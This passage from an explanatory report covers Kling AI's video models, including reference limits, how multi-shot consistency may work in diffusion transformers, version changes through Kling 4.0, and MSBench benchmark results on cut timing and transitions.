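Then the advertiser finds a video with a camera movement she wants Omni to copy. Adding the video reduces the limit from seven references to four, so she has to cut three. She can free up one place by combining the two kitchen images into a single scene element, and another by using new photographs of Lena in her apron, so that the costume no longer needs its own element. The poster is the least important of the remaining five, so she drops it and describes it in words.

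The four remaining references fit, but Omar's element still isn't allowed because it comes from a video. The advertiser has to rebuild it from at least two photographs. She also loses both voices, since the model can't generate sound when it works from a video, and would have to record the conversation separately and match it to the lip movements. According to Alibaba Cloud, a clip guided by a video can last at most ten seconds, so she also has to cut two seconds from the plan.

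That is a lot to give up for a camera movement. If the camera only moves slowly towards the table, one sentence in the prompt would probably be enough, and the scene would keep all seven references, the voices and the full 12 seconds. A reference video makes more sense for a silent scene, or for a movement that is hard to describe.

Video 3.0 would suit this scene too. The advertiser could make a start frame of Lena and Omar at the table with the teapot between them, then bind Lena, Omar and the teapot as three elements. The frame would supply the apron, the poster and the visible part of the kitchen, but the model would have to invent the opposite side of the room when the camera turned round. The teapot would also have to be on the table from the start, so Lena couldn't take it out of a cupboard.

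### Within one clip and from one clip to the next

An element can help a subject look the same in every shot of a single generation and across separately generated clips, which might be set in different places or made weeks apart. Consistency within one generation doesn't guarantee consistency across separate ones.

Shots in the same generation can share details that are not in any reference. If the model generates blue tiles behind Omar in the first shot, it can use the same tiles when the camera returns to him. To keep the tiles in a second generation, the creator would have to supply them, perhaps by saving a frame from the first clip as a reference image. The creator would also have to supply any changes that happen during the scene. If Omar spills tea on his sleeve, he may begin the next clip with a clean shirt, because his element contains only his usual appearance.

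Small errors can also add up between clips. If Omar's nose comes out slightly too narrow in one clip and slightly too wide in the next, each version may look close to the reference, but the two differ from each other more than either differs from the reference. Within a single generation, the nose may instead be too narrow in every shot, so the shots match one another but not the real Omar. An advertiser using a famous actor would care about that error, but someone with an invented character might never notice it.

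Kling AI's samples include both separate clips and shots within a single clip, but the guides number both as shots, which can be confusing. In the Element Library guide, a cat in a banana costume meets a young woman on a Tokyo street in "Shot 1" and plays beside her on a sofa in "Shot 2". These are separate clips that reuse the same elements. In the Omni guide, the numbered shots of the train conversation all belong to one clip.

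## What is known about how such a model works inside?

Kling AI has published almost nothing about how the 3.0 models work. Its user guides refer to a "unified model training framework" but don't give the network's design, size or training data. The launch press release, reproduced in Utusan Malaysia's *Kling AI Launches 3.0 Model* (2026), says one "native multimodal architecture" handles text, start frames, references and video editing. Kling AI's *All You Need to Know About Kling VIDEO 3.0* (2026) says the framework also merges picture and sound generation into a single stream. That probably means one network produces both together, but Kling AI doesn't explain how.

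There appears to be no technical report on Kling 3.0. At launch, the AI news site The Decoder reported that technical documentation wasn't available yet and mentioned the Kling Team's *Kling-Omni* (December 2025). That paper describes Video O1, the model that Video 3.0 Omni replaced. Research papers on other systems fill some of the gaps, and Kling staff co-wrote two of them. We can only infer that Kling 3.0 uses similar methods.

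### The design of Video O1

*Kling-Omni* describes three components that handle a request in turn:

1. The Prompt Enhancer, a language model that also accepts images and video, rewrites the creator's request to resemble the descriptions in the training data.
2. The Omni-Generator produces a low-resolution video from the rewritten prompt and the references.
3. The super-resolution module adds fine detail, working from the low-resolution video and the creator's inputs.

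The generator works with text, images and video as tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a small piece of the input, such as part of a word or a patch of a picture. Text and visual tokens share one numerical space, so the network can compare them directly and connect "the woman by the window" with a photograph of her. Kling AI says that Omni treats images, videos, elements and text all as prompts, which suggests that 3.0 works the same way, but the company has documented the mechanism only for O1.

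O1 could already use several images of one subject, but Kling AI's comparison of the models lists it as having neither multi-shot generation nor native audio, the two main additions in 3.0. The Kling Team had removed videos with abrupt scene changes and incoherent shot transitions from O1's training data to keep the model from learning unnatural jumps. O1 could still turn a grid of storyboard pictures into a sequence of several shots, so it had some ability to cut. Kling AI presumably trained 3.0 on more videos with well-made cuts, but it hasn't confirmed this.

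### From noise to video

O1's generator is a diffusion transformer. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce a video. A transformer, the type of network also used in language models, predicts what to remove.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MultiShotMaster*, give a compact version of the mathematics for their own multi-shot system, which they developed partly at the Kling Team. An autoencoder first compresses a training video into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent. The training process then mixes this latent, z₀, with random noise, ε, in a proportion set by τ:

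z_τ = (1 − τ)z₀ + τε

The mixture of video and noise is the clean video at τ = 0 and pure noise at τ = 1. The network receives the mixture, the value of τ and the text, and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the video (z₀) to the noise (ε).

To generate a new video, the system starts with pure noise. The network predicts the direction, the system moves the numbers a small distance in the opposite direction, and the network predicts again from the result. After the last step, the autoencoder converts the latent into frames.

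Suppose one number in the latent starts at −0.4 and should end at 0.8. The direction from video to noise is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2, so ten equal steps in reverse would each add 0.12. A real network can't predict the end point exactly at the start, however, because many faces fit a prompt for a young woman. Its early predictions are close to an average of the possible faces, and they settle on one face as the noise clears. Separate runs of the same prompt usually produce different women because they start from different noise.

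O1 originally had to run its network 150 times to generate each video. The Kling Team then used a technique called distillation to train a faster version that needs ten runs. Kling AI hasn't published how many runs 3.0 needs, or the exact noise formula for either model.

### Why shots generated together can match

A transformer passes information between tokens through attention. For each token, it calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against the keys of all the tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. It then uses this average to update the token. The formula for the averages is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key.

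In the train scene, Cindy speaks in shot 2 and again in shot 4. If the network processes both shots together, a patch of her face in shot 4 can give a high weight to the matching patches in shot 2, and vice versa. Both shots start as noise, and at every step the prediction for each depends partly on the other, so the two faces take shape together. If the shots were generated in separate runs, they would share only the text and any references.

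Attention lets the network match a person across shots, but the network also has to learn that a person's face stays the same after a cut. Edited films are good training data for this because the same actor usually appears in more than one shot. The system in *HoloCine* (2025), which generates scenes of up to a minute, was trained on 400,000 multi-shot samples from films and television series.

*HoloCine* also includes the most direct test of this explanation. The developers trained a version in which tokens could attend only to tokens in the same shot, although all the shots still shared an overall text description. In the example they show, an old man's face and appearance changed drastically between shots. The average consistency score fell less sharply, from 0.723 to 0.676, perhaps because the shared description kept some features similar. The accuracy of the cuts barely changed, at 0.968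 compared with 0.974. This supports treating subject consistency and storyboarding as separate abilities, because attention between shots mattered for the man's identity but hardly affected the cuts.

*MultiShotMaster* offers weaker evidence. The paper tests two other models, VACE and Phantom, by running each one once per shot with the same reference images. In one example, a woman wore different clothes in the first and third shots. These models differ from MultiShotMaster in other ways, so separate runs may not be the only cause. Still, the example shows that reference images don't guarantee that a subject will look the same across shots.

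Generating shots together can also preserve details that are not central to the prompt. In one HoloCine video, a blue magnet in the background of shot 1 reappears in the same place in shot 5, after a shot without it. The blue tiles in the kitchen example could persist in the same way. But this tendency can cause mistakes. In another HoloCine video, someone pours water into an empty glass, and the glass is empty again in the next shot. A creator who wants a spill or a torn sleeve to last would do well to mention it again in later shots.

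Applying this explanation to Kling is an inference. *Kling-Omni* implies that O1's main generator uses full attention, in which every token can attend to every other. For 3.0, Kling AI confirms only that the user receives several shots from one generation, and that generation could in principle involve several internal passes.

### Marking the cuts and dividing the text

Full attention causes a problem at cuts. Many video models encode the order of frames with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position in time, height and width. The comparison between two tokens then depends on the distance between them, and closer tokens tend to receive more weight.

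With ordinary numbering, the last frame of Cindy's close-up and the first frame of Mike's are one position apart, like any two neighbouring frames within a shot, so the network has no signal that the picture should jump. MultiShotMaster solves this by adding a gap of φ to the time position at each cut, so a frame at time t in shot i has the position t + iφ. With the default φ of 0.5, the frames on either side of a cut are 1.5 positions apart. Distances within a shot are always whole numbers, so a distance of 1.5 always indicates a cut.

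This change made the cuts more precise without enlarging the network. They fell an average of 1.7 frames from the planned times, compared with 4.7 without the gap. Scene consistency scores were slightly higher without the gap, but only because the picture often failed to change at a planned cut.

The text also needs to be divided by shot. MultiShotMaster combines an overall description of the people and setting with a separate description for each shot, and connects each combination only to the frames of that shot. HoloCine does much the same by restricting attention. For example, the tokens of shot 3 can attend to the overall description and the text for shot 3, but not to the text for shot 2. In a test without this restriction, the system stayed in the opening scene instead of showing the requested new views.

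The two systems differ more in how the shots share visual information:

| | MultiShotMaster | HoloCine |
|---|---|---|
| What marks a cut | An extra gap between time positions | A change in the text available to the frames |
| Text for each shot | Overall description and the shot's own text | Overall description and the shot's own text |
| Attention between shots | Every frame with every other frame | Every frame with a summary of each shot, such as its first frame |
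| Training videos | 1 to 5 shots, 5 to 20 seconds | Up to 13 shots, about 5, 15 or 60 seconds |

HoloCine's summaries greatly reduce computation. For five shots of 20 frames each, full attention compares 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of frames. HoloCine compares the frames within each shot and then compares every frame with five summary frames, for a total of 5 × (20 × 20 + 20 × 5) = 2,500 pairs. Its consistency score was almost the same as with full attention. The saving grows with the number of shots, so a system limited to six shots and 15 seconds benefits less.

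According to *Rethinking Position Embedding as a Context Controller* (2026), EchoShot, a system for multi-shot portrait videos, also shifts the positions at each cut and aligns each shot with its own caption. Kling 3.0 could use either method, both or neither.

Kling's custom plans have no field for an overall description. If the later shots of the street corner plan keep the phone booth from shot 1, the model might carry it over through attention to the first shot's picture. The model might also give every shot access to the whole plan, or a component like O1's Prompt Enhancer might copy the setting into each shot's text. Kling AI hasn't published enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

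In Kling's automatic mode, some part of the system has to choose the length of each shot, whereas MultiShotMaster and HoloCine receive the lengths as input, as Huang, Liang and colleagues note in *MSBench* (2026). A language model might choose them by writing a shot plan before video generation begins, which would be a natural extension of what the Prompt Enhancer does in O1.

### How reference images enter the process

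*VINO* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), the other project with Kling staff, gives a detailed example of how references can work. It describes a single model that generates and edits both images and videos. The model builds on HunyuanVideo, an openly available video model, so Kling's design may differ.

VINO encodes each reference image in two ways. A vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, converts the image into tokens that capture its general meaning, such as a woman in a striped shirt. These tokens lose fine detail, so an autoencoder also converts the image into latent tokens that preserve details such as the width of the stripes. VINO places the same start and end markers around both sets of tokens, which helps the network group them as one reference.

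The reference's latent tokens are in the same sequence as the noisy tokens of the new video. At each denoising step, the video tokens can attend to them, much as they can attend to tokens from another shot. Unlike another shot, the reference is already a finished picture, so separate clips can use it too.

Without the markers, the network treated still reference images as part of the moving video, and the first generated frames came out distorted. Chen and colleagues also varied how strongly the references influenced the result. A stronger influence made the subject look more like the reference images, but too strong an influence almost froze the video, so keeping a face very consistent may reduce movement.

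In a multi-shot clip, the network also has to use each reference in the right shot. MultiShotMaster gives a reference the same position as the part of the video where the subject should appear. It also prevents each shot from attending to references meant for other shots, which makes a character's features less likely to appear in the wrong shot. In Omni, an "@" mention in a shot's text could provide similar guidance, but Kling AI hasn't described how the model uses it.

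A model can also take in reference images as extra channels, which are additional numbers on each token, instead of as separate tokens. *OmniShow* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding placeholder frames to the video and attaching the reference images to them. In the paper's tests, this preserved a subject's appearance better than separate tokens did. Omni more likely uses separate tokens, given O1's design, but 3.0 could use either method.

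Longer inputs also require much more computation, because the computation for full attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. Chen and colleagues report that VINO becomes much slower when a user supplies a video together with many images. The Kling Team faced the same problem with O1 and roughly doubled its speed by storing some calculations for reuse. The extra computation may be one reason Omni accepts fewer references alongside a video, though Kling AI does not explain the limit.

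## What changed from earlier Kling versions, and what came after?

In December 2025, Kling AI released Video 2.6, which could generate speech and sound but didn't let creators attach elements to a clip, and Video O1, which accepted elements and reference images but produced silent clips. Two months later, the 3.0 series supported sound and elements in both models and added multi-shot modes, which neither earlier model had.

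### Video 2.6: speech without elements

Kling AI released Video 2.6 on 3 December 2025, according to Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches Video 2.6 Model with "Simultaneous Audio-Visual Generation" Capability* (2025). Video 2.6 was the first Kling model with native audio. It could generate speech in Chinese and English, and its clips lasted either 5 or 10 seconds.

For conversations, Kling AI's *KLING VIDEO 2.6 User Guide* (2025) recommends giving every character a unique label, avoiding pronouns and describing a character's action just before their line. If two lines followed each other without a linking word such as "immediately", one character might speak both. A stronger option was to write "this is when the speaker switches" between them. The street corner prompt for 3.0 Omni uses "he" and "she" freely, so Kling AI apparently expects the newer model to handle pronouns.

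Video 2.6 also had Voice Control, which let a creator save a voice from a recording of 5 to 30 seconds and use it by typing its name after a character's label in the prompt. This worked only for clips made from an image, and Kling AI warned that results might get worse with three or more speakers. The company's table comparing 2.6 with 3.0 omits Voice Control, which makes voice binding look newer than it is. Video 3.0 added the ability to store the voice in an element together with the character's appearance.

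The same table marks 2.6 as having no multi-shot mode. It had no separate setting for the number of shots or the length of each, but creators could still ask for cuts in the prompt. In one 2.6 sample, a man serves his girlfriend a burnt fried egg, and the prompt includes a cut from the egg to the couple smiling. The prompt for another includes rapid cuts between a rapper's face, his hands and the dancers around him.

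### Video O1: elements without sound

Video O1 came out on 1 December 2025, according to *Kling O1*, an article by the video-editing software company VEED. Before O1, creators had to switch between separate models or tools for jobs such as working from references, filling in the video between two frames and editing a clip. Kling AI's *KLING VIDEO O1 User Guide* (2025) presents O1 as a single model for all of these.

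Omni kept O1's reference limits. It mainly added the ability to create elements from a video of a character and to save voices with elements.

O1 also let creators build a scene one shot at a time. They supplied a clip of 3 to 10 seconds and asked for the shot before or after it. One of Kling AI's prompts for a next shot describes the view from the back seat of a car as the two men in front turn away from each other to look out of their windows. A prompt for a previous shot describes the older man walking to the driver's door and getting in. The supplied clip gave the model much more information about the people and the car than a text description would. But each new shot required another generation, and creators still had to join the clips.

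Kling AI said in the O1 guide that video consistency was "now resolved" and promised "industrial-grade consistency" for every character in every shot. It used "industrial-grade consistency" again for 3.0 Omni, while also calling Omni's consistency a significant improvement over O1's. If O1 had solved the problem, there would have been little left to improve, so the phrase doesn't help in judging either model.

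### The four models compared

The table combines Kling AI's capability tables with details from its user guides:

| | Video 2.6 | Video O1 | Video 3.0 | Video 3.0 Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest clip | 10 seconds (5 or 10 only) | 10 seconds (3 to 10) | 15 seconds (3 to 15) | 15 seconds (3 to 15) |
| Multi-shot modes | No | No | Yes, up to six shots | Yes, up to six shots |
| Element types | None | Built from images | Built from images or a character video, attached to a start frame | Built from images or a character video, with or without a start frame |
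| Voice binding | Voice named in the prompt, only for clips made from an image | No | Voice saved with a character element | Voice saved with a character element |
| Native audio | Yes, with speech in two languages | No | Yes, with speech in five languages | Yes, with speech in five languages, but not when the creator supplies a video |

Video 3.0 kept the sound generation of 2.6 and added elements, while Omni kept O1's elements and added sound. Kling AI's publicity sometimes blurs this difference. *Everything You Need to Know About Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni* (2026) contrasts Omni with earlier models that needed lip-syncing after the video was finished. That was true of O1, but 2.6 already generated speech and picture together.

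### One scene, before and after

Kling AI's sample scene with Grace, Alan and their Samoyed has three shots and lasts eight seconds. In the first three seconds, Grace is eating cookies on the sofa when Alan walks in with the dog. The dog lunges for her cookie, and she tells Alan to watch it. A two-second close-up shows Alan joking that the dog likes cookies more than him. In the last three seconds, Grace replies in close-up that the dog has good taste.

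With Video 2.6, a creator who wanted to control every shot would have had to:

1. Make three start frames in an image program, with matching people, clothes and furniture.
2. Save a voice for Grace and another for Alan, and name the right one in each prompt.
3. Generate three clips of five seconds each, the shortest length available.
4. Trim 15 seconds of video down to eight, join the clips and even out the background sound.

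O1 would have made the pictures easier to match but left all the sound to the creator:

1. Build elements for Grace, Alan and the dog from photographs, and add a picture of the living room.
2. Generate three silent clips of three seconds each.
3. Trim one second from Alan's close-up and join the clips.
4. Record the dialogue, match it to the lip movements and add the other sounds.

A creator could have combined the two models by generating each shot in O1, then using a frame from that shot as the start frame for a version with speech in 2.6. Eight seconds of video would have taken at least six generations.

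With 3.0 Omni, there are two steps:

1. Build the elements, using short videos of Grace and Alan that also supply their voices.
2. Write the three-shot plan and generate the whole scene.

One disadvantage of the new method is that if Alan's face comes out wrong in the second shot, generating the scene again also replaces the two good shots. Suppose each shot has an 80% chance of coming out well, independently of the others. All three would succeed only about 51% of the time, so the creator would generate nearly 16 seconds of video on average to get a good scene. Making the shots separately in O1 and repeating only the failures would require about 11 seconds of video. But this calculation favours O1 because it ignores the dialogue and counts each shot as good even if it doesn't match its neighbours.

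### 4K output in April 2026

The main later change to the 3.0 series was 4K output, which launched on 23 April 2026, according to a company article from May (Kling AI, 2026). The models could previously generate video at up to 1080p. A 4K frame is 3840 by 2160 pixels, twice the width and height of a 1080p frame, so a face 40 pixels wide at 1080p is 80 pixels wide in 4K.

The extra pixels could help keep subjects consistent. Creators who needed 4K before April could use an upscaler, a program that enlarges a finished video and fills in the missing detail. Wonder Studios, one of the customers Kling AI quotes, complains that upscalers tend to change the characters. An ordinary upscaler has no access to a character's element, so it may add detail that doesn't match the real face. Having more pixels per face also matters in crowd scenes. Kling AI cites director Cao Han's animated feature *Born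 of the Tide*, which often has dozens of characters in one frame.

Kling AI calls the new output "native" 4K but hasn't explained how the model produces it. If 3.0 adds the detail in a separate module, as O1 did, it is still enlarging a smaller picture, though with more information about the characters than an external upscaling program has. The only evidence that 4K keeps characters more consistent is praise from customers chosen by Kling AI, with no measurements.

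### Kling 4.0

Kling AI announced its next model, Kling 4.0, on 28 September 2026. The same day, it opened a faster and cheaper version, 4.0 Flash, to a small group of subscribers, as 杨 reported on Wallstreetcn. The full model followed on 15 October (钛媒体, *可灵4.0正式全量上线*). The API opened on 21 October, according to *Kling 4.0 API正式首发上线* (温, 2026).

Kling 4.0 raised several of the limits that affect multi-shot scenes in 3.0. Most of the figures below come from 杨's launch report on DoNews. The language list comes from *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR 与 30 秒视频生成* (杨, 2026), which reproduces Kling AI's feature list.

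| | 3.0 series | Kling 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single generation | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| References | 7 images and elements, or 4 plus one video (Omni) | 15 in total, with at most 10 images, 5 videos and 7 elements |
| Images that fix a moment in the clip | A start frame and an end frame | Up to 10 keyframes |
| Longest prompt | 2,500 characters | 8,000 tokens |
| Spoken languages | 5 | At least 9, including French, German, Portuguese and Hindi |

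The longer clip solves the timing problem in the street corner scene because it can give the man another second for his question without shortening any other shot.

The higher reference limit would let the advertiser with the teapot add her camera-movement video without dropping any of her seven references. That makes eight items, or ten if the two voices count separately, and both totals are within the limit. 杨 describes references for characters, movement and sound as working together, so the advertiser could probably keep the generated speech too, though the report doesn't cover that exact case.

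References can also guide the cutting in 4.0. The model accepts a storyboard as a reference image, and it can copy the pacing and arrangement of shots from a reference video while replacing the products and people. An advertiser could supply an existing advertisement whose editing they like instead of describing every cut. Kling AI didn't present 3.0 Omni's reference videos as a way to copy a whole sequence of shots.

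The launch reports for 4.0 don't give a maximum number of shots, so it is unclear whether it allows more than six. If the limit is still six, a 30-second clip with six shots would average five seconds per shot instead of two and a half. That would leave more time for dialogue, but a scene with eight cuts would still need more than one generation.

Kling 4.0 replaced the separate start and end frames with keyframes, according to *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了* (数字生命卡兹克, 2026), a hands-on review published the morning after the launch. Creators can now fix moments in the middle of a clip as well as at its ends. This could keep a costume or room consistent more precisely than describing it again in the text. The reviewer made one clip from four keyframes and praised the transitions between them, but didn't say whether keyframes work equally well on either side of a hard cut.

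Most of the review's other examples were meant to be a single continuous shot, so they show little about cutting. The examples include a chase through a city, a fight in a lift and a 30-second circus scene. The most demanding use of references replaces Gandalf in a clip from *The Lord of the Rings* with a robot. The robot has to look worried until a butterfly reaches its hand, then change to the happy face in another reference picture. 数字生命卡兹克 was pleased with the result but didn't say how many attempts it took, despite naming attempts per usable clip as one of two extra measures that matter for a video model.

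A 30-second clip at 1080p cost 450 credits in the full 4.0 model, or 15 credits per second. At launch, 3.0 cost 12 credits per second for 1080p video with sound. The reviewer recommends trying out ideas in 4.0 Flash, which cost 120 credits for 20 seconds at 720p, before making the final version in the full model.

At its full release, 4.0 could double the length of a scene made in one generation. Kling AI also plans to let creators extend a 4.0 clip several times, up to a total of two minutes. 杨's article on Wallstreetcn listed this among the model's features in September, but the DoNews report on the October launch describes it as still to come.

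## Does the video follow the shot plan and keep its subjects in a controlled test?

MSBench, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues released on 24 November 2026, tests how closely video models follow a timed shot plan. Kling 3.0 made nearly every shot change in the scripts, usually close to the right time. But it almost always used a hard cut, even when the script specified a dissolve, fade or wipe. Clothes, objects and places mostly stayed the same from shot to shot, while faces were less consistent.

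The test used only text prompts, so the results show how well Kling 3.0 keeps a subject consistent without elements, reference images or a start frame. They don't measure how much those tools help.

### How the test works

Each of the 300 scripts gives every shot's start and end time, its content, and the camera's angle, framing and movement. It also describes the people and objects that appear and specifies the transition between shots. The transition can be a hard cut, a dissolve (the two pictures blend), a fade (the picture gradually appears or disappears) or a wipe (a boundary sweeps across the frame). One script, for example, shows a Christmas tree in a square and then three stockings beside a fireplace.

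The scripts come in three lengths:

| Clip length | Scripts | Shots in each script | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 125 | 2 | 14 |
| 8 seconds | 125 | 2 to 4 | 14 |
| 15 seconds | 50 | 4 to 6 | 9 |

Most of the results below come from the base set, which consists of the 4- and 8-second scripts. Three-quarters of its 250 scripts have only two shots, so they are much simpler than Kling AI's street corner scene. The 15-second scripts are closer to that scene, but only nine systems can generate clips of that length directly.

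The systems tested include Kling 2.6 and 3.0, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, Google's Veo 3.1, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, and the research systems described earlier, HoloCine and MultiShotMaster. Huang and colleagues cite Kling AI's guide to Video 3.0, so "Kling 3.0" presumably means that model, not Omni.

Each system made one video per script, for a total of 3,950 videos, so the results aren't a selection of the best attempts, unlike Kling AI's launch samples.

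Software and AI models then scored the videos on 11 measures, each from 0 to 100. To check the scores, five computer vision researchers rated 780 of the videos. The table gives the rank correlation between the automatic scores and the average human ratings for the measures most relevant to this section. A correlation of 1 means both put the videos in the same order, and 0 means there is no relation.

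| Measure | What it covers | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Transition control | Whether each requested transition appears and has the right type | 0.90 |
| Cut timing | How closely the shots match the planned times | 0.82 |
| Camera control | Framing, angle and movement | 0.66 |
| Face consistency | Whether a person's face stays the same across shots | 0.63 |
| Entity consistency | Whether a person, animal or object otherwise keeps its appearance | 0.46 |
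| Background consistency | Whether a place keeps its layout and fixed features | 0.39 |

The measures of cutting are therefore more trustworthy than most of the measures of consistency.

The final score is the average of four scores, for visual quality, motion, following the script and consistency across shots. Three people also chose the better video in 540 pairs, each made from one script. The ranking of the 14 systems by final score correlated at 0.87 with their ranking by these choices.

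The final score is less useful for comparing individual clips. It predicted the preferred video in 67% of the judgments that weren't ties, whereas one human judge's choice predicted another's in 77%.

### Kling 2.6 and 3.0 on the same scripts

The two Kling models had the following results on the base set:

| Measure | Kling 2.6 | Kling 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested transitions present | 34.7 | 97.4 |
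| Transition type correct, when present | 35.0 | 39.7 |
| Transition control (the two combined) | 12.1 | 38.7 |
| Cut timing | 31.7 | 82.4 |
| Camera control | 30.0 | 57.8 |
| Final score | 53.9 | 74.3 |

Kling 3.0 came third, behind Seedance 2.0 (79.6) and MiniMax H3 (78.9), an openly available model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Kling 2.6 came twelfth. The order at the top doesn't depend much on the choice of scripts. Huang and colleagues recalculated the ranking 2,000 times with random selections from the base set, and Kling 3.0 came third every time.

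The transition control score multiplies the share of requested transitions that appear by the share of those that have the right type. Kling 3.0 produces 97.4% of requested transitions, but only 39.7% of those have the right type, so it scores 38.7 out of 100. Kling 2.6 produces 34.7%, and 35.0% of those have the right type, so it scores 12.1.

The models' type scores of 35.0 and 39.7 look similar because they exclude transitions that never appeared. A model that made one correct cut and none of the other requested transitions would get a perfect type score. Multiplying the two numbers prevents this.

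Kling 3.0 improved just as much at producing the requested number of shots, which it did in 95% of its videos, compared with about 28% for Kling 2.6. This is the clearest evidence that the newer model can produce several planned shots in one generation, because both models received the same scripts and nobody hand-picked the results.

Kling 3.0's 20-point lead in the final score exaggerates how much better its videos look. On visual quality, it scored lower than Kling 2.6, at roughly 81 compared with 86. About two-thirds of the lead comes from consistency, mostly because a video with only one shot gets a consistency score of zero when the script requires a comparison between shots. Kling 2.6 made many single-shot videos, so it lost points for the missing cut and again for the comparisons this made impossible.

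That scoring rule makes sense for a multi-shot test, because otherwise a single take would get excellent consistency scores without having to match two shots. But it also means the final scores aren't a general judgment of the two models, which matters to someone who only wants single-shot videos.

### How close the cuts are to the planned times

The cut timing score is e^(−E/T), where T is the length of the clip and E is the total timing error, both in seconds. Suppose a four-second script has two shots of two seconds each, joined by a hard cut. If the cut comes half a second late, the end of the first shot and the start of the second are each half a second off, so E is 1 and the score is e^(−1/4), or 78 out of 100.

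If the model never cuts, the first shot runs two seconds too long and the second is missing. The formula counts the missing two seconds double, so E is 2 + 4 = 6 and the score is 100 × e^(−6/4), or about 22.

Kling 2.6's average of 31.7 is much closer to the score for no cut than to the score for a slightly late one. Clip length could explain part of the low average, because Kling 2.6 makes clips of 5 or 10 seconds while the scripts last 4 or 8, and Huang and colleagues don't explain how they handled the difference. But an untrimmed clip with perfect cuts would lose only about 20 points for running too long.

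Kling 3.0's average of 82.4 is about the score a cut would get in the four-second example if it were 0.4 seconds off. Its plain hard cuts were probably more accurate than that on average, because the formula also counts errors in the length of a transition. A hard cut has no length, so using one in place of a half-second dissolve adds at least half a second to E.

A 0.4-second error may be hard to notice in a conversation, but it would be obvious in a music video, where the cuts have to match the beat.

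Kling 3.0 had the best cut timing of the seven commercial-style models that Huang and colleagues class as natively multi-shot. Seedance 2.0 averaged about 70 and MiniMax H3 about 60, although both ranked above Kling overall. Only MultiShotMaster, which is outside that group, had better cut timing than Kling, at about 87, and it receives the length of each shot as a separate input.

### Camera directions

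The camera control score averages framing, angle and movement. The software gives partial credit for near misses, such as a view one step wider than requested, and no credit for a missing shot. Kling 2.6's videos were missing about a third of the shots, which partly explains its score of 30.0. Adjusting for the missing shots gives about 47 for Kling 2.6 and 59 for Kling 3.0. Kling 3.0 still follows camera directions better, but its lead is much smaller than in the original scores.

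A score of 57.8 is low given the company's promise of precise control over each shot, though it is about the same as Seedance 2.0's. Across all 14 systems, common requests worked best. Shots that did appear scored 76.0 for an eye-level view and 73.6 for a still camera, but 26.6 for a tracking shot, 26.2 for an extreme close-up and 14.3 for a tilted view. When a system got the camera wrong, it most often kept the camera still, used a wider view or filmed from eye level.

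These figures combine results from strong and weak systems, so Kling 3.0 may do better on the difficult requests. They are still a rough guide to which shots a creator should check most carefully. These include the moving-camera shots in Kling AI's snow ride, which make up at least four of its six, and the extreme close-up of a woman's lips and earrings in the street corner scene.

### Why a dissolve can become a hard cut

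The overall type score of 39.7 hides a sharp split between hard cuts and everything else. The next table gives the percentage of requested transitions that appeared with the right type in the base set:

| Requested transition | Kling 2.6 | Kling 3.0 | Seedance 2.0 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut | 3.1 | 96.9 | 92.2 | 90.6 |
| Dissolve | 36.6 | 0.0 | 78.9 | 85.9 |
| Fade | 1.5 | 10.3 | 75.0 | 89.7 |
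| Wipe | 12.7 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |

Kling 3.0 produced none of the requested dissolves or wipes in these videos. It got 3.6% of all the gradual transitions right, or about 7 out of 194, compared with 17.5% for Kling 2.6. The newer model is worse at gradual transitions but much better at hard cuts.

A system that always used a hard cut would get a type score of 37.5, because hard cuts make up 37.5% of the transitions in the scripts, averaged over the videos. Kling 3.0 scores only about two points higher. It mostly gets the type right when the script calls for the one it uses anyway.

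Kling 2.6 seems to have the opposite tendency, toward dissolves. In a separate experiment with 24 scripts that each requested a hard cut to a new place, it changed shots in 15 videos and used a dissolve in 11 of those. Some of its correct dissolves in the main test may therefore also have been luck.

Errors in detecting transitions are unlikely to explain Kling 3.0's result. Huang and colleagues used one detector for hard cuts, another for gradual transitions, and a vision-language model for unclear cases. A person corrected the software's detections on 84 other videos, including some from Kling 3.0, and these corrections showed that it had found and labelled most transitions correctly. The same software also detected many dissolves in the videos from Seedance and MiniMax.

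A model could recognise that a prompt calls for a new shot at two seconds without having learned to produce a dissolve. For a hard cut, it only has to switch shots at the right point, because each frame belongs entirely to one shot. A one-second dissolve requires it to generate about 24 blended frames in which the first shot fades out as the second fades in.

Training data may be the reason. *HoloCine* and *MultiShotMaster* show that models can learn multi-shot scenes from edited videos, but developers often clean these videos first. *CineTrans* (2025) trained its model on a collection based on 633,000 edited videos from Vimeo. It removed the frames of every gradual transition it detected, because those frames don't clearly belong to one shot. *MoGA* (2025), which presents a system for generating longer videos, also trimmed frames where two shots overlapped. Training data cleaned this way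 contains many changes of shot but hardly any complete dissolves.

The same idea could explain why Kling 2.6 produced dissolves more readily than hard cuts. Developers of single-shot models usually split their training videos wherever software detects a cut. Common detectors find hard cuts well but miss many gradual transitions, so some dissolves would remain inside clips meant to contain one shot. The model would then learn to make dissolves but have few examples of hard cuts. Two other single-shot models in the test, Hailuo 2.3 and HYVideo 1.5, also produced dissolves far more often than hard cuts when the script called for them.

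Kling AI hasn't published the training data for either model, so this is a plausible guess. Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax H3 show that the problem is avoidable. Huang and colleagues recommend training on clips with each transition labeled, so that the model can connect the word "dissolve" with the blended frames.

The weakness isn't specific to these scripts. In *Beyond Coherence* (Zeng, Liao and colleagues, 2026), Kling V3 scored 0.956 out of 1 for the number of shots and 0.911 for their lengths, but only 0.476 for transition effects.

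This matters more for some scenes than others. More than half of the transitions in MSBench are gradual, whereas the train conversation contains only hard cuts. A creator who needs a dissolve, perhaps to introduce a memory, can generate a hard cut in Kling and add the dissolve in an editing program. The two shots overlap during the dissolve, so a one-second dissolve shortens the finished clip by one second.

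### Cuts within one place

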